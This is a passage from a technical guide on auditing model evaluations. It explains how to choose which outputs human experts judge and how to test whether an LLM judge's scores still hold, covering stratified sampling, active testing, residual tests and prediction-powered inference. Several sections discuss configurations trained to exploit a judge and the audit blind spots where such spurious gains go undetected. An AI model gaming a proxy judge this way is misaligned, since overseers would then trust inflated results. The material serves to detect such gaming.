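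The usual response is to choose a share of the audits at random, as the IRS does. Every cell then has some chance of selection, so the estimated failure rate includes failures that the score misses. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with several LLM judges that all failed on the same 8 per cent of cases. Its confidence intervals remained valid because they relied on randomised human audits and not on the judges' accuracy, although worse judges increased the number of human labels needed.

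A random sample can give an unbiased estimate and still have a low chance of detecting a failure. Suppose a new kind of failure affects 12 of the 240 cells and the risk score does not account for it. Three random cells have a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of the 12, and six have a 27 per cent chance. A small random share will therefore miss most new failures in any single audit, but it works better for a team that audits regularly. If the same failure persists, twenty audits with three random cells each have about a 95 per cent chance of including an affected cell.

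Each discovery can then improve the score. A team that finds invented citations in one randomly chosen cell can write a quick check for them and run it on the other 239 cells. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, similarly recommends feeding audit results back into the models that choose whom to audit.

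## Choosing which outputs the experts see

A cell chosen for audit usually has more prompts than the experts can judge. Suppose it has 1,000, each with one answer from the new model and one from the baseline, and the team can pay for 263 comparisons. The team wants to estimate the win rate the experts would report if they judged all 1,000 pairs. Choosing the pairs well makes the estimate more precise, but relying too heavily on the proxy to choose them can hide the errors the team is looking for.

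### Random samples and score bands

The simplest method is to draw the 263 pairs at random. The resulting win rate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated samples. Its variance is

S² × (1/n − 1/N)

where S² is the variance of the expert verdicts across the whole cell, n is the number of pairs judged and N is the number in the cell. When verdicts split evenly, S² is 0.25 and the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. If the 1,000 prompts only stand in for the many others that users might send, the team should leave out the 1/N term, and the standard error is 3.1 points.

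By chance, a random sample may include too many prompts on which the new model does well. The team can reduce this risk by sampling within bands of proxy score:

1. Give every pair a proxy score, such as the judge's probability that the new answer is better. Run the judge with the answers in both orders and average the results, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.
2. Sort the pairs by score and cut the list into bands of equal size.
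3. Draw the same share of pairs at random from each band.
4. Average the expert verdicts within each band, then average the bands in proportion to their size.

The proxy only decides which pairs share a band, and the estimate uses only expert verdicts, so a biased proxy can't bias the result. Differences between bands no longer add to the sampling error, because every sample has the same mix of bands. Suppose experts prefer the new answer on 80 per cent of the pairs in one half of the cell and 40 per cent in the other. The overall win rate is 60 per cent and the variance of a single verdict is 0.24. The variance within the halves averages 0.20, so sampling them separately gives the same precision with about 17 per cent fewer judgements.

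If the scores are unrelated to the experts' preferences, the bands are just random groups and the method does about as well as a simple random sample. But the team shouldn't reduce its audit budget in advance, because the scores may predict expert verdicts poorly in cells where training has exploited the judge. The method might then not reduce the number of audits needed to detect spurious gains in those cells.

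### Neyman allocation

Proportional sampling gives two bands of equal size the same number of labels, even if the experts nearly always agree on the winner in one band and split evenly in the other. Neyman allocation shifts labels toward the bands where verdicts vary more, by giving each band labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts.

| | Share of outputs | Standard deviation | Product | Share of labels |
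|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum A | 80% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 62% |
| Stratum B | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 38% |

With n labels in a large cell, Neyman allocation gives a variance of (0.16 + 0.10)²/n, or 0.0676/n. This is about 18 per cent lower than the variance under proportional allocation, which is (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.5²)/n, or 0.082/n.

The team still has to weight the two strata by their shares of the outputs. A yes-or-no verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.2 when 96 per cent of the answers are "yes", and 0.5 when the answers split evenly. If strata A and B have those rates, the true overall rate is 86.8 per cent, but a plain average of the labels would give about 78 per cent because stratum B is over-represented.

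Neyman allocation helps less when the verdicts are preferences between two similar models. The standard deviation is 0.5 at a 50 per cent win rate and still 0.46 at 70 per cent, so the method samples most bands at nearly the same rate. In the earlier example, where the two halves had win rates of 80 and 40 per cent, the variance would be only about 1 per cent lower than with proportional sampling. Neyman allocation helps more with pass-or-fail verdicts, such as whether a summary contains a factual error, because some bands may have almost no failures.

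The standard deviations are also unknown until the experts have judged the outputs, and a bad guess can increase the variance. Suppose the proxy gives a standard deviation of 0.05 in stratum A, but the expert verdicts there split evenly. Stratum A then gets 29 per cent of the labels instead of the 80 per cent it would get under proportional allocation, and the variance is 2.3 times as high.

### Active testing

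Active testing gives each output its own selection probability. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, start from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The aim is to estimate the average loss over a pool of outputs. They train a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the correct answers, and use it to work out the loss that they should expect on each output. For numerical predictions with squared error:

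expected loss = (model's prediction − surrogate's prediction)² + variance of the surrogate's prediction

An output has a high probability of being drawn if the surrogate disagrees with the model or is uncertain. The program draws one output at random according to these probabilities, an expert labels it, and the surrogate can learn from the label before the next draw.

The sample contains too many bad outputs, so a plain average would overstate the loss. Kossen and colleagues correct this with LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator:

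estimated loss = (1/M) × Σ vₘℓₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

M is the number of labels, N is the number of outputs in the pool, ℓₘ is the loss of the m-th output labelled, and qₘ is the probability that the program would pick that output at step m. At step m there are N − m + 1 outputs left, so a uniform draw would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) is this uniform probability divided by qₘ.

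If every draw is uniform, the term in square brackets is zero, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the plain average. With few labels and a large pool, an output picked at twice the uniform probability has a weight of about one half, and one picked at a tenth of the uniform probability has a weight of about 10. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) adjusts for drawing without replacement. It is zero when the experts label the whole pool, since every output should then count equally.

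Ideally, each output's probability would be proportional to its loss, just as each item's probability in the financial audits would be proportional to its true value. The surrogate only approximates the losses, so Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability for every output to limit the weights.

On image classification, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the simpler datasets, and about half as many for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The results depended heavily on the surrogate used to choose images. Using the tested model's own uncertainty gave worse results than random sampling for one network trained on only 250 images. On CIFAR-100, the model's uncertainty underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude, because the model was confident and wrong. An ensemble of separately trained networks caught most of these mistakes. For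 the network trained on 250 images, the best surrogate was a random forest, a quite different kind of model that takes little compute and tended to make different mistakes.

An auditor may care more about the difference between the expert's verdict and the proxy's than about the output's quality. This difference can be positive or negative, so the probability of selecting an output should increase with the difference's expected absolute size. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) similarly samples outputs according to the part of the loss that a proxy is expected to miss. It also mixes in a small share of uniform sampling, which limits the weights just as the random share of audits did for cells. If the share is 20 per cent, no LURE weight can exceed 5.

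Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Active Surrogate Estimators* that because LURE cannot revise a weight after the draw, bad weights from early draws, when the surrogate has learned little, can greatly increase the variance. Their alternative drops the weights and uses the surrogate to predict the loss on every output in the pool. This was more efficient on image classification, but any error in the surrogate directly affects the estimate. A team that used a language model as the surrogate would again be relying on an automatic judge.

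### Extending the method to language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much compute for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead made a surrogate by giving a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt, and never updated it. The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model chose useful test items for the 70-billion version, even when the researchers had not run the larger model on the whole pool.

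On four text classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or hate speech, the median reduction in error compared with random sampling was 32 per cent, and reductions of 25 to 50 per cent were typical. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a random sample would need about 47 per cent more labels to match the median reduction.

The method failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose movie review sentences for testing a model of the same size. Mislabelled sentences caused the failure, making up 75 per cent of the 45 on which the tested model's loss was highest. Filtering out high-loss sentences solved the problem. Experts also make mistakes, and a method that favours surprising outputs gives those mistakes more influence. An audit team can ask a second expert to check surprising verdicts, but it should not discard them without checking,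 because they may be evidence that the proxy is wrong.

Classification has a short list of possible answers, whereas most audited outputs are free text. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that LURE did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks when models wrote out their answers. Uncertainty about the next token partly reflects different ways to phrase the same answer, but measuring uncertainty about the meaning instead did not solve the problem. The surrogate was often confident on questions that were hard for the tested model, and the few such questions in the sample received very large weights.

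Their method replaces the individual weights with strata. A small surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method groups the questions by how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions with ten identical answers form one stratum, and the rest form four. With p as the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one, a stratum of N outputs receives labels in proportion to

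N × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

The square root, which lies between 0 and 0.5, replaces the unknown standard deviation. Adding 0.75 keeps the sampling rate in each stratum at or above 60 per cent of the rate in any other. The surrogate can therefore shift labels towards questions that look difficult without leaving the apparently easy ones almost unchecked.

The method needed 15.0 to 28.0 per cent fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same squared error, an average of 22.9 per cent fewer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions, it needed 144 labels to match random sampling with 200. In a separate comparison on that benchmark, squared error relative to random sampling was 91.4 per cent for proportional allocation across the same strata, 83.7 per cent for the method, and 82.8 per cent for allocation with the true standard deviations. At 100 labels the method had lower error than allocation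 with the true standard deviations, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

The researchers deliberately chose benchmarks whose answers a program could check against a key, and they describe open-ended answers as an unsolved problem. The savings therefore may not carry over to expert preferences between two summaries.

### Does the sampling or the estimation help?

Proxy scores can help a team choose its sample and correct the estimate afterwards. Studies often combine the two uses and compare the result with a method that ignores the scores, but in October 2026 Liu, Zou and colleagues tested each use separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those that each method requested. They repeated this thousands of times and compared the estimates with the true average.

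Three datasets contained human preferences between pairs of answers: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two language models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, scored every pair. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contained 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. People had marked whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic metric, AutoAIS, supplied the proxy scores. In the main experiments, each method could request labels for a quarter of the items.

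The reference method split the outputs into ten score bands, sampled from each band in proportion to its size, and did not use the scores after that. Where a dataset had natural groups, such as task types, each group had its own ten bands. The table gives the squared error of each other method divided by that of the reference method, so values below 1 are better than the reference.

| Dataset | No score bands | Labels allocated by judge's uncertainty | Best possible allocation |
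|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena | 1.07–1.40 | 1.00–1.04 | 0.97–0.99 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1.42–1.62 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.89–0.92 |
| AttributedQA | 1.5–3.0 for most systems | 0.51–1.72 | 0.31–0.92 |

On the preference data, the bands alone reduced squared error by 7 to 38 per cent. To confirm that this reduction came from information in the scores, the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The bands then gave no benefit, but they did not make the estimates noticeably worse.

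Once the ten bands were in place, correcting the estimate with the scores added little. Even the best fixed linear correction, which requires knowing all the human labels, reduced squared error by only another 1.00 to 5.27 per cent. Without bands, similar corrections reduced it by about 5 to 38 per cent on the preference data. The bands and the corrections use much of the same information, so combining them reduces error by less than the sum of their separate reductions.

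Unequal allocation was riskier. The researchers used the judge's probabilities to predict how much human verdicts would vary in each band, then applied Neyman's rule. On AttributedQA, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5 per cent reduction to a 71.7 per cent increase.

In the system with the largest reduction, the human verdicts were identical within each of the five lowest bands, so moving labels out of those bands added no variance. In the system with the largest increase, AutoAIS gave the answers in the top band scores of almost 1, which implied that nearly all of them were well supported. The rule therefore cut the band's quota from 25 labels to 5, but people had accepted only 77 per cent of those answers. With 100 answers in the band, the cut multiplied its contribution to the variance by more than six.

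This system and the one with the second-largest increase, 51.3 per cent, both reranked candidates before giving a final result. If a system selects candidates by a score similar to the evaluation metric, it will fill the top band with items that score highly whether or not they are good. Configurations trained against a judge could produce the same pattern.

Less confident probabilities usually gave better allocations. Making the probabilities more extreme raised squared error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them more moderate reduced it in 20. Moderating them also brought the quotas closer to proportional in nearly every test.

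A team could instead use some of its labels in a pilot to learn where verdicts vary. When the pilot used about a fifth of the labels and the estimate averaged all the labels in each band, quotas based on the pilot did worse than quotas based on the judge's probabilities for all 19 AttributedQA systems. Quotas halfway between the two did better than the judge-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data.

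The compromise also made the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals unreliable, as they contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. This is partly because a band whose verdicts happen to look predictable in the pilot gets few further labels, so those unusual early verdicts dominate its average.

More elaborate ways of selecting individual outputs also did not consistently beat the simple reference, proportional sampling within bands. One active inference method was more accurate than its own uniform sampling control for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the reference for only four. Using LURE to choose outputs inside the bands gave no consistent improvement either.

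Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling in five to ten score bands, or fewer when labels are scarce. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, using ten bands in each of four task groups left 30 of the 40 bands with two labels each, and five bands per group worked better. A cell with 263 comparisons can support ten bands of about 26 labels each, while one with 17 can support perhaps two or three bands.

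### When the proxy is confidently wrong

Unequal allocation is a particular problem in audits because training tends to push a model towards outputs that the proxy overrates. If the team samples fewer outputs where the proxy is confident, it may undersample the ones that produce a spurious gain.

Suppose the new model has learned a format that the judge scores highly. On 200 of the 1,000 pairs, the judge gives the new answer a 99 per cent probability of being better. On the other 800, it gives 50 per cent. The new model's overall win rate under the judge is therefore about 60 per cent. The experts have no preference in either group, so the true win rate is 50 per cent and the whole proxy gap comes from the 200 pairs.

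With 263 labels, experts would label about 53 of those 200 pairs under proportional sampling, but only about 12 under Neyman allocation based on the judge's probabilities. The estimate is still unbiased under Neyman allocation, but the chance of detecting that the experts' win rate is below the judge's falls from roughly 89 to 72 per cent.

Comparing the experts with the judge separately in each group would help. If the judge were right, the new answer should win nearly all of the 12 comparisons, but on average it will win only six. Expert error makes this difference harder to detect. If the experts err 20 per cent of the time, the team should expect only nine or ten wins even when the judge is right, so 12 labels are weak evidence and 53 are much better.

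The worst choice is to send the experts only the pairs on which the judge is unsure. In this example, the experts would prefer the new answer half the time, as the judge predicted. The team would wrongly conclude that the judge was accurate, and labeling more pairs of that kind would not correct the mistake. Skipping outputs that look safe is an established way to save money. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) mentions an earlier translation evaluation in which people did not review items where automatic metrics reported no errors.

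A team should sample every score band, including those where the proxy judge's confidence is high. Proportional sampling does this automatically. The team can also use part of the budget to target suspicious outputs, identified by signals that don't depend on that confidence, such as disagreement with a judge from another model family or a large change in length. If it does, it has to record each output's chance of selection and weight the verdicts accordingly.

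Experts don't need to see pairs in which the new model and the baseline give identical answers, because those comparisons are ties by definition. The team can leave these pairs out of the sample but must still count them in the cell's win rate, treating ties the same way as for the proxy.

### Choosing outputs that separate configurations

A team that wants to rank several configurations has a reason to prefer prompts on which they differ. If every configuration gives nearly the same answer, the experts' verdicts reveal little about which is best. Zouhar and colleagues tested several ways to find informative items for ranking translation and summarisation systems:

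- *Metric variance* selects items on which an automatic metric gives the systems widely different scores.
- *Metric consistency* selects items on which the metric ranks the systems in nearly the same order as it does over the whole test set.
- *Output diversity* selects items on which the systems' outputs are least alike.
- *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each item is and how well it separates strong systems from weak ones.

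On nine language pairs from the 2023 WMT competition, selecting items by metric consistency required 71 per cent as many items as random selection to recover the human ranking equally well. Selecting by output diversity required 77 per cent, and by metric variance 81 per cent. On summaries from 17 models, metric consistency again required about 71 per cent.

These savings depended on a good metric. With the overlap metrics BLEU and chrF, selecting by metric score was no better than selecting at random, and sometimes worse. Zouhar and colleagues also advise against selecting the items with the lowest average scores, because difficult items tend to take longer to judge and, if difficulty is measured on only some of the systems, the test disadvantages those systems.

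A team can't use a sample designed for ranking to estimate the size of a gain. Suppose a new model and the baseline are equally good on 70 per cent of prompts, where their answers are almost the same, and experts prefer the new model on 80 per cent of the rest. The true win rate is 59 per cent, counting ties as half a win. If the team shows the experts only the prompts on which the answers differ, it will measure a win rate of 80 per cent. Weighting can't correct this, because the other prompts had no chance of selection.

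Selecting prompts by metric consistency is also poorly suited to auditing the metric itself, because it favours prompts that support the metric's overall ranking and may leave out evidence that the ranking is wrong. Selecting by output diversity is safer because it does not use quality scores.

More precise estimates for individual systems don't guarantee a better choice among them. In the AttributedQA experiments by Liu, Zou and colleagues, allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty improved the estimates for most systems but made it harder to identify the best one. With 100 labels per system, it led to the wrong choice 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 10.1 per cent for proportional sampling. With 250, the figures were 2.8 and 0.9 per cent.

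The accuracy of a ranking depends on errors in the estimated differences between systems. If all systems answer the same unusually easy questions, their estimates rise together and much of the error cancels. Unequal quotas can weaken this effect and make the estimates for the front-runners less precise. To keep as many prompts in common as possible when the score bands differ between systems, the researchers shuffled the prompts once and used that order for every system. They then filled each band with the first prompts on the list that belonged to it. An audit team can do the same for competing configurations.

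Some teams want to measure the judge's overall agreement with people instead of a model's gain. For this purpose, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of outputs and computes how well the judge agrees with several other language models on each one. People then annotate the subset on which this agreement is closest to its value over the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, the method estimated the judge's agreement with people with 18.7 per cent less error than random subsets did, and it needed 32.5 per cent fewer annotations for the same accuracy.

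With this method, the estimate is no longer unbiased. If the judge and the other models share a fault, a subset can match their agreement perfectly and still contain too few of the outputs that would expose the fault. The method also estimates a correlation, which can be high even when the proxy gain is spurious.

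## Testing the gap and using proxy scores to save labels

The team also has a proxy score for every output the experts judge. Comparing each output's proxy score with its expert judgement shows whether the proxy still works in that cell. The comparison can also make the estimate of the true gain more precise, so the team needs fewer expert judgements, or *labels*. The savings are usually modest and tend to be smallest in cells where the proxy has failed.

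### The residual test

A judge's score of 0.8 may not mean that experts prefer the new answer 80 per cent of the time, so the team first calibrates the proxy in a setting where it has plenty of labels. The team fits a function f that maps each proxy score S to the average expert label Y at that score. A common choice is isotonic regression, which lets f take any shape as long as a higher score never gives a lower prediction.

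In a new cell, experts label n outputs drawn at random. Each output has a *residual*, which is the expert label minus the calibrated proxy score, Y − f(S). If the calibration still holds, the residuals average zero apart from chance. To test this, the team computes:

z = mean residual / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the residuals. The cut-off is again ±1.96. A negative value means the calibrated proxy score is too high for the cell.

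In the Swahili cell, the judge preferred the new summary on 60 per cent of 200 pairs, and the experts preferred it on 52 per cent. Suppose that on English leaflets, experts preferred the new summary on 75 per cent of the pairs where the judge did, and on 30 per cent of the other pairs. The calibrated prediction for Swahili is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.57, and the mean residual is 0.52 − 0.57 = −0.05. The residuals have a spread of about 0.45, so z is −1.6 and the cell passes.

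The judge's raw figure of 60 per cent was significantly too high, but part of that error also occurs in English, and calibration removes that part. Passing the test means only that the labels are compatible with a true win rate of 57 per cent, and a gain of 7 points is still spurious if the threshold is 8.

The number of labels for 90 per cent power depends on the spread s and on g, the smallest gap that the team wants to detect:

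n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × s²/g² ≈ 10.5 × s²/g²

Testing for a gap of 0.05 when the spread is 0.25 takes about 263 labels. This is the same number as for a 60 per cent win rate because the spread is five times the effect in both cases. For the win rate, yes-or-no verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the margin was 0.10. A spread of 0.25 is realistic if experts grade on a fine scale from 0 to 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, the residual spread stays near 0.45 unless the proxy predicts individual verdicts very well.

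The formula assumes the calibration is exact. If f is estimated from m labels, its error adds roughly s²/m to the variance, and this example then requires 1/n + 1/m = 1/263. With 1,000 calibration labels, the new cell needs about 357 labels. With only 263 calibration labels, no number of labels in the new cell is enough. A team that can't collect a large calibration sample can skip this step and compare the experts' win rate directly with the proxy's.

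### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan built their method, Causal Judge Evaluation, around the residual test. They collected answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts from five policies, each a combination of a model and its instructions. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor and confusing answers.

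GPT-4.1-nano judged every answer. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers calibrated the judge on the base policy and then tested the other four, using reference scores for a quarter of the answers. To correct for running four tests, they lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.0125. Three policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, which means the calibrated judge rated it 0.31 too high on average.

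When a policy fails, Landesberg and Narayan advise recalibrating with labels from that policy or declining to report its score. The team could also add the mean residual to the score, but this corrects only the average.

Calibration helped more with estimating how good each policy was than with ranking policies. Confidence intervals from the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while intervals that allowed for calibration error contained it about 95 per cent of the time. Raw scores ordered 90.9 per cent of pairs of policies correctly, calibrated scores 91.8 per cent, and scores calibrated on both the judge's verdict and answer length 94.4 per cent. Using the full set of prompts, with 5 per cent of them labelled, the method ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. That cost excludes the labels for the residual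 tests, which the researchers expect to add 10 to 20 per cent at first.

The experiment is weaker evidence for an audit of trained configurations than these figures suggest. The reference was a stronger model rather than people, and OpenAI developed both it and the judge, so the two may share errors. None of the five policies had been trained against the judge. The one failure was also very large. If the residual spread was near 0.25, about ten labels would have been enough to find it.

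A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to what an auditor faces. GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to MBPP programming problems, with unit tests as the reference. The mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006), so the model overrated its own code by an amount a casual check would probably miss.

Calibration also becomes unreliable outside the range of scores in the calibration sample. Isotonic regression makes the same prediction for every score above the highest one in the sample. Training against a judge tends to push scores up, so a new configuration may have many outputs above that maximum. Landesberg and Narayan treat a cell as suspect if more than 5 per cent of its scores fall outside the range.

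### A pass with few labels

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each policy. The table gives the smallest gap that such a test detects with 90 per cent power.

| Labels | Significance level | Spread 0.25 (graded scores) | Spread 0.45 (yes-or-no verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.0125 | 0.134 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.0125 | 0.067 | 0.12 |

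Fifty labels are enough to catch a policy that is broken outright, but too few to reliably catch the gap in the invented example, where the proxy overstates a bad cell's win rate by 10 points. With a spread of 0.45 and an exact calibration, a test on 50 labels would miss that gap about 65 per cent of the time. Since one cell in ten is bad, passing the test would lower the probability that a cell is bad only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. Passing a test on 200 labels would lower it to about 1.4 per cent.

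For this reason, a team should report the confidence interval for the mean residual alongside the verdict. With 50 labels and a spread of 0.25, a 90 per cent interval extends about 0.06 either side of the mean. If gaps of 0.05 matter, even a mean residual of zero leaves the cell undecided.

### Errors that cancel

The mean residual can be zero even when the proxy is wrong about most outputs. Suppose half the Swahili leaflets concern vaccination and half concern diet, and the calibrated judge rates the new summaries 0.10 too high on vaccination and 0.10 too low on diet. The errors cancel, so the cell will pass in 95 per cent of samples however many labels the team collects.

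The estimate of the cell's average gain is correct here, but only for this mix of prompts. If 80 per cent of the leaflets in actual use are about vaccination, the judge overstates the average gain by 0.06. Whatever the mix, the model is worse for readers of vaccination leaflets than the average implies.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the outputs into ten groups by score and checking the mean residual in each. With 200 labels and a spread of 0.25, each group has only 20 labels, so the check detects only gaps of about 0.18 or more. With a sample this small, two groups chosen beforehand work better. With 100 labels each for vaccination and diet, the team would find either error more than 95 per cent of the time. Sensible splits, such as long against short answers, follow known weaknesses of the proxy.

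### Prediction-powered inference

The residuals can also improve the estimate of the true gain. The method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which adds a correction from the labelled outputs to the proxy's average:

estimate = mean proxy score on the N unlabelled outputs + mean (expert label − proxy score) on the n labelled outputs

Suppose the cell has 1,000 pairs and the experts label 263. On the other 737, the judge picks the new answer 60 per cent of the time. On the labelled pairs, the judge picks it 61 per cent of the time and the experts 53 per cent. The correction is 53 − 61 = −8 points, so the estimate is 60 − 8 = 52 per cent.

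If the labels are a random sample from the same cell, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the correction removes the judge's average error. A correction measured in English would carry over to Swahili only if the judge's average error were the same in both. The correction term is also the mean residual of the uncalibrated proxy, so a team can use one set of labels for both the test and the estimate.

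How many labels this saves depends on how well the proxy predicts individual verdicts. As Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, explain, a refinement called PPI++ multiplies the proxy scores in both terms by a weight λ. At λ = 0 the estimate is the plain average of the labels, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. When there are many unlabelled outputs, the variance is close to

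Var(Y − λP)/n = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_P + λ²σ_P²)/n

where P is the proxy score, σ_Y and σ_P are the standard deviations of the labels and the scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest at λ = ρσ_Y/σ_P, where it equals

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n

With labels alone, the variance would be σ_Y²/n, so the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ². The last two columns apply this to a test that needs 263 labels without the proxy. The column for ordinary PPI assumes that labels and scores have equal variance.

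| Correlation within the cell | Labels saved | Labels needed with the best λ | Labels needed with ordinary PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 239 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 197 | 263 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 134 | 158 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 50 | 53 |

Ordinary PPI makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is below 0.5, because the proxy adds more noise than it removes. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than with the labels alone, but the team will have trouble estimating λ from very few labels.

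The saving depends on the correlation between the proxy and the expert on individual outputs in that cell. For pairwise verdicts that split about evenly, this correlation equals 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which the proxy and the expert agree. The automated grader in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation of 0.32 and a saving of 10 per cent of the labels. Even a grader that matched the experts' own agreement rate of 71 per cent would save only about 18 per cent. Halving the number of labels requires the proxy to agree with the experts about 85 per cent of the time.

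The saving shrinks further if unlabelled outputs are scarce. If the 1,000 prompts are a sample of those users might send, the saving is ρ² × N/(N + n). With 737 unlabelled pairs and a correlation of 0.5, it drops from 25 to 18 per cent.

### Separate corrections for different kinds of output

A judge may score factual answers accurately but open-ended advice poorly. A single λ then gives its scores too little weight on the factual answers and too much on the advice. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the outputs into strata, apply PPI++ with a separate λ in each, and average the results, weighted by stratum size. They prove that with large samples and a suitable allocation of labels, the variance is no higher than with a single correction.

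Suppose the cell has two equally large strata with the same win rate, and the judge's correlation with the experts is 0.8 in the first and zero in the second. The correlation over the whole cell is 0.4, so a single correction saves 16 per cent of the labels. Correcting each stratum separately saves 64 per cent in the first and nothing in the second, an average of 32 per cent.

Each stratum must be large enough for the team to estimate a separate λ for it. The benefit also overlaps with the gain from sampling within bands of proxy score. Liu, Zou and colleagues found in October 2026 that, after such sampling, a correction removed only another 1 to 5 per cent of the squared error. Stratified PPI should therefore help most where the team expects the judge's accuracy to vary with something other than the score, such as the type of question.

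### Active statistical inference

PPI draws the labelled outputs with equal probability. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, instead choose more of the outputs on which the proxy is likely to be wrong. Each output gets a probability π of receiving a label, roughly in proportion to the expected size of the proxy's error. The estimate is the average over all outputs of

proxy score + (expert label − proxy score) × ξ/π

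where ξ is 1 if the output received a label and 0 if not. The division by π is the same inverse weighting that corrects for unequal selection of cells. If π is the same everywhere, the method reduces to ordinary PPI.

For a judge that gives a probability p that the new answer is better, the usual measure of expected error is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. Zrnic and Candès report that, on data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, the method can save over 80 per cent of the labels a classical random sample needs. The classical sample did not use predictions, so part of that saving comes from the proxy scores rather than from choosing which outputs to label.

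This rule has the same weakness as other sampling by the judge's confidence, but the consequences can be more severe. In the earlier example, the judge was wrongly 99 per cent sure that the new answer was better on 200 of 1,000 pairs and undecided on the rest. With a budget of 263 labels, the rule labels each of the 200 confident pairs with a probability of about 0.7 per cent, so on average it labels only one or two of them. The standard error of the estimated win rate is 12 points, compared with 3 for uniform sampling.

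In about 27 per cent of samples, the experts will see none of the confident pairs. The estimate will then be near 60 per cent, the judge's figure, with an apparent standard error of only 2 or 3 points. The method is still unbiased, because in other samples a single confident pair with a weight of about 150 pulls the estimate far below the truth. These errors cancel only over many audits, which doesn't help a team that runs one.

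*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that this happens with real data. Li and colleagues estimated a president's approval rating from a survey, using a predictor trained on a small dataset. The predictor's uncertainty estimates were so poor that active sampling gave a less accurate result than uniform sampling with the same number of labels.

The researchers solve this by mixing the two sets of probabilities. One form is (1 − r) × active + r × uniform, where they choose r between 0 and 1 to minimise the estimated variance. Because they have to estimate where the proxy's errors are, they also offer a cautious version that chooses the mixture with the smallest worst-case variance when those estimates can be off by up to a set amount. In the example with 200 confident pairs, an equal mixture reduces the standard error from 12 points to 3.3.

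Li and colleagues prove that the best mixture is at least as precise as either of its parts, but the proof assumes large samples and accurate error estimates. Past audits won't reveal a fault that training has just introduced, so a team should estimate the errors from a first random batch in the cell itself.

A newer method, OPAL, learns a smooth curve relating labelling probability to uncertainty, so the probability need not be proportional to uncertainty when uncertainty is very low or very high (Ma and Candès, 2026, *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*). The method fits the curve to suit the quantity being estimated. In one example, Ma and Candès used chest X-rays and an existing classifier to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients over and under 40. The estimate was as precise as one from nearly three times as many randomly chosen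 labels.

An evaluation team could use this to compare two languages, where the quantity of interest is the difference between the cells' win rates. However, the X-ray classifier was a specialist model, and the patients' scans had not been optimized to score well on it. The problem is much harder when a configuration has been trained against its judge.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

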